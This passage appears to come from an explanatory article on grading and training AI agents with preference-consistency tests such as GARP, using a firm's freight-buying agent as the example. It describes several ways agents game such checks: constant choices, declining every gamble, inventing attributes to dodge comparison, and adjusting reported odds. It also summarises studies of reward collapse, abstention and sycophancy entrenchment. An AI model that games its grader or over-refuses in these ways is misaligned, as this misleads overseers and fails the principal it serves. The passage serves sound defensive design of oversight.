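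In each batch of questions, Andrews would again fix one role for the model, such as a weather forecaster or an investor. Within that role, he would put the same problem in several wordings and penalise contradictions between the answers. The underlying difficulty, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), is that the classical theory assumes a single agent facing explicit budgets, while a language model's "budget" is often just part of a prompt.

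Coherence does not guarantee good goals, so Andrews presents the penalties only as an addition to other training signals. The choice of theorem also matters, because a penalty based on expected utility would train the agent out of any dislike of unknown odds. The test for unknown odds covers only payoffs in money.

The proposal is largely untried. The nearest evidence is from *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026), which trained a forecasting model on invented purchases that satisfy GARP. The model's errors in predicting real people's purchases fell by 17% to 18%, and by 31% for the next purchase alone, even though most of those people violate GARP. But *GARP-EFM* used GARP to generate examples, not as a reward, so the model was not rewarded for looking consistent.

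### Perfect scores without good decisions

An agent that gains from a high consistency score may find an easier way to get one than deciding well. It could always spend half its budget on each service, which satisfies GARP at any prices, regardless of what the firm needs. When choosing from menus, it could always pick the same action. PrefGraph's documentation warns that a model that always picks the same wrong answer scores perfectly.

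Training experiments have produced this result. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues had a model answer each mathematics problem 32 times and rewarded the answers that agreed with the majority. At first it improved about as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. On the hardest set of problems, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while its reward jumped, because the model had learned to give the same final answer to almost every problem. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding agreement with the majority drives a model towards always giving its most likely answer, right or wrong. Agreement between repeated answers is a cruder standard than GARP, but a constant rule that ignores what the principal wants gets a perfect score on both.

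An agent can also avoid contradictions by declining every gamble, since some low risk tolerance always fits that pattern. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, studied a similar choice in which models gain one point for a right answer, lose a set number for a wrong one and score zero for declining to answer. If a wrong answer loses 4.5 points, a model should answer whenever it is more than 82% sure. They prove that training can instead push a model towards declining everything under certain conditions, one of which is that answering every question loses points on average. The average reward then rises from a negative value towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress. Developers usually add a penalty for straying from the original model, but its effect weakens along with the reward signal as the model declines more often.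 In their experiments, within ten training steps, language models stopped answering questions they could still solve.

Comparing the agent's choices with the stated tolerance exposes this strategy if the log includes gambles worth taking. An agent that declined everything in the six-entry log would fail on entry 1. A stronger safeguard would adapt Che and colleagues' remedy, which makes the model answer every question and state its confidence, trains it to be correct and well calibrated, and applies the threshold only afterwards. A firm could likewise have its agent estimate the odds of every gamble and use a fixed formula with the $25,000 tolerance to accept or decline. The agent would then gain nothing by refusing, though it could still influence the decision by misstating the odds.

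An agent that writes its own menus can also make its choices impossible to compare. It could give each freight quote a separate "relationship score", or record every booking as a special case. With three attributes, one of two random quotes dominates the other 25% of the time. Adding two invented attributes cuts that to about 6%. The principal should therefore fix the list of attributes and contexts in advance. The grader should also track how many pairs of decisions are comparable each month, because a sudden drop may mean the agent is avoiding the test.

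### Flag, penalty or gate

A grader can treat a failed test as a flag and send the decision to a person for review. A developer can treat it as a penalty and lower the agent's score or its reward in training. A firm can treat it as a gate and block the action or take the agent out of service. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for training language models to be consistent and describe two ways to do it. A developer can trade consistency against other goals, much like a penalty, or allow only models that satisfy a consistency rule, much like a gate. They warn that either approach could produce a model so cautious that it never says anything it might contradict, and they advise against training for consistency alone.

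Adding penalties together lets an agent make up for a serious failure with easy successes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this effect in a medical advice model trained on the weighted sum of many criteria. Training raised the model's score on criteria of that kind from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on doctor-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In one case the advice to call an ambulance first appeared more than 2,000 characters into the answer. The researchers then gave credit for a group of criteria only if the answer met all of them and avoided a named failure. This brought the two scores to 35.0 and 36.8, which was an improvement, but the score on the doctors' criteria was still well below the original 54.1. In the six-entry log, a penalty that counted errors would treat the $5 mistake in entry 4 like the $13,300 one in entry 6. Weighting errors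 by their cost would fix that, but a long run of sensible small decisions could still outweigh one ruinous gamble.

A gate prevents that trade, and it suits limits that the principal has stated. Checking each gamble against the firm's tolerance would have stopped entry 6 before the agent accepted it. GARP makes a poor gate because it would have stopped 84% of the students who chose among three assets, and because it can block a good choice that conflicts with an earlier mistake. If entry 3 was the bad purchase, a GARP gate would have blocked entry 5 just as the agent began to buy what the firm needed.

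Consistency training can also entrench the wrong values. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained 108 models to have known faults and then applied seven methods that make a model agree with itself. The methods reduced reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in a task) in 63% of runs, but they reduced sycophancy (here, confirming a user's wrong answers) in only 25% and usually made it worse. The sycophantic answers were much more uniform than the reward-hacking ones, which may explain why training for agreement reinforced them. However, retraining models on their own answers, with no consistency method, reduced reward hacking about as often, and sycophancy hardly grew on average in models that already had ordinary instruction training.

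Training an agent that has drifted could remove the contradictions by removing what is left of its old values. After entry 6, an agent that always favoured B and always took large gambles would be as consistent as one that went back to its earlier choices. Africa and Mani advise testing models for harmful behaviour again after consistency training. A developer who uses these penalties should do the same, and keep a set of the principal's own choices out of training to use in that test.

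It is safest to treat contradictions as flags, because the reviewer can then ask about a project or a supply limit before anyone acts. But if the firm later retrains the agent on the reviewer's verdicts, the agent still has an incentive to game the tests. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that even a correctly applied list of criteria can favour worse answers when it omits important faults. A reviewer should therefore sometimes judge whole decisions without looking at the test results.

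### Who should write the log

The agent should write as little of the log as possible. Two training studies support keeping a model from controlling the standard it is judged by. *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning* (2026) warns that a model rewarded for marking an object's location in a video consistently can learn to mark nothing. It addresses this by fixing the target answers before training starts. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports more stable training when the reward doesn't come from the current version of the model.

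For the furniture importer, a separate gateway can record the menus and the agent's replies, but only the agent can supply the probabilities it acted on. The agent should submit them before it chooses, and the gateway should then lock them so the agent can't adjust them to fit the choice or the outcome.

The importer should supply its own standards and check the numbers in any that a language model drafts. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examined models that turn a person's description of their preferences into money values, and found that the models' judgements of single items and of pairs of offers don't fit the same set of values. If a model generated new values for the importer each month, the freight agent could appear to have changed how it makes decisions when only the standard had changed.
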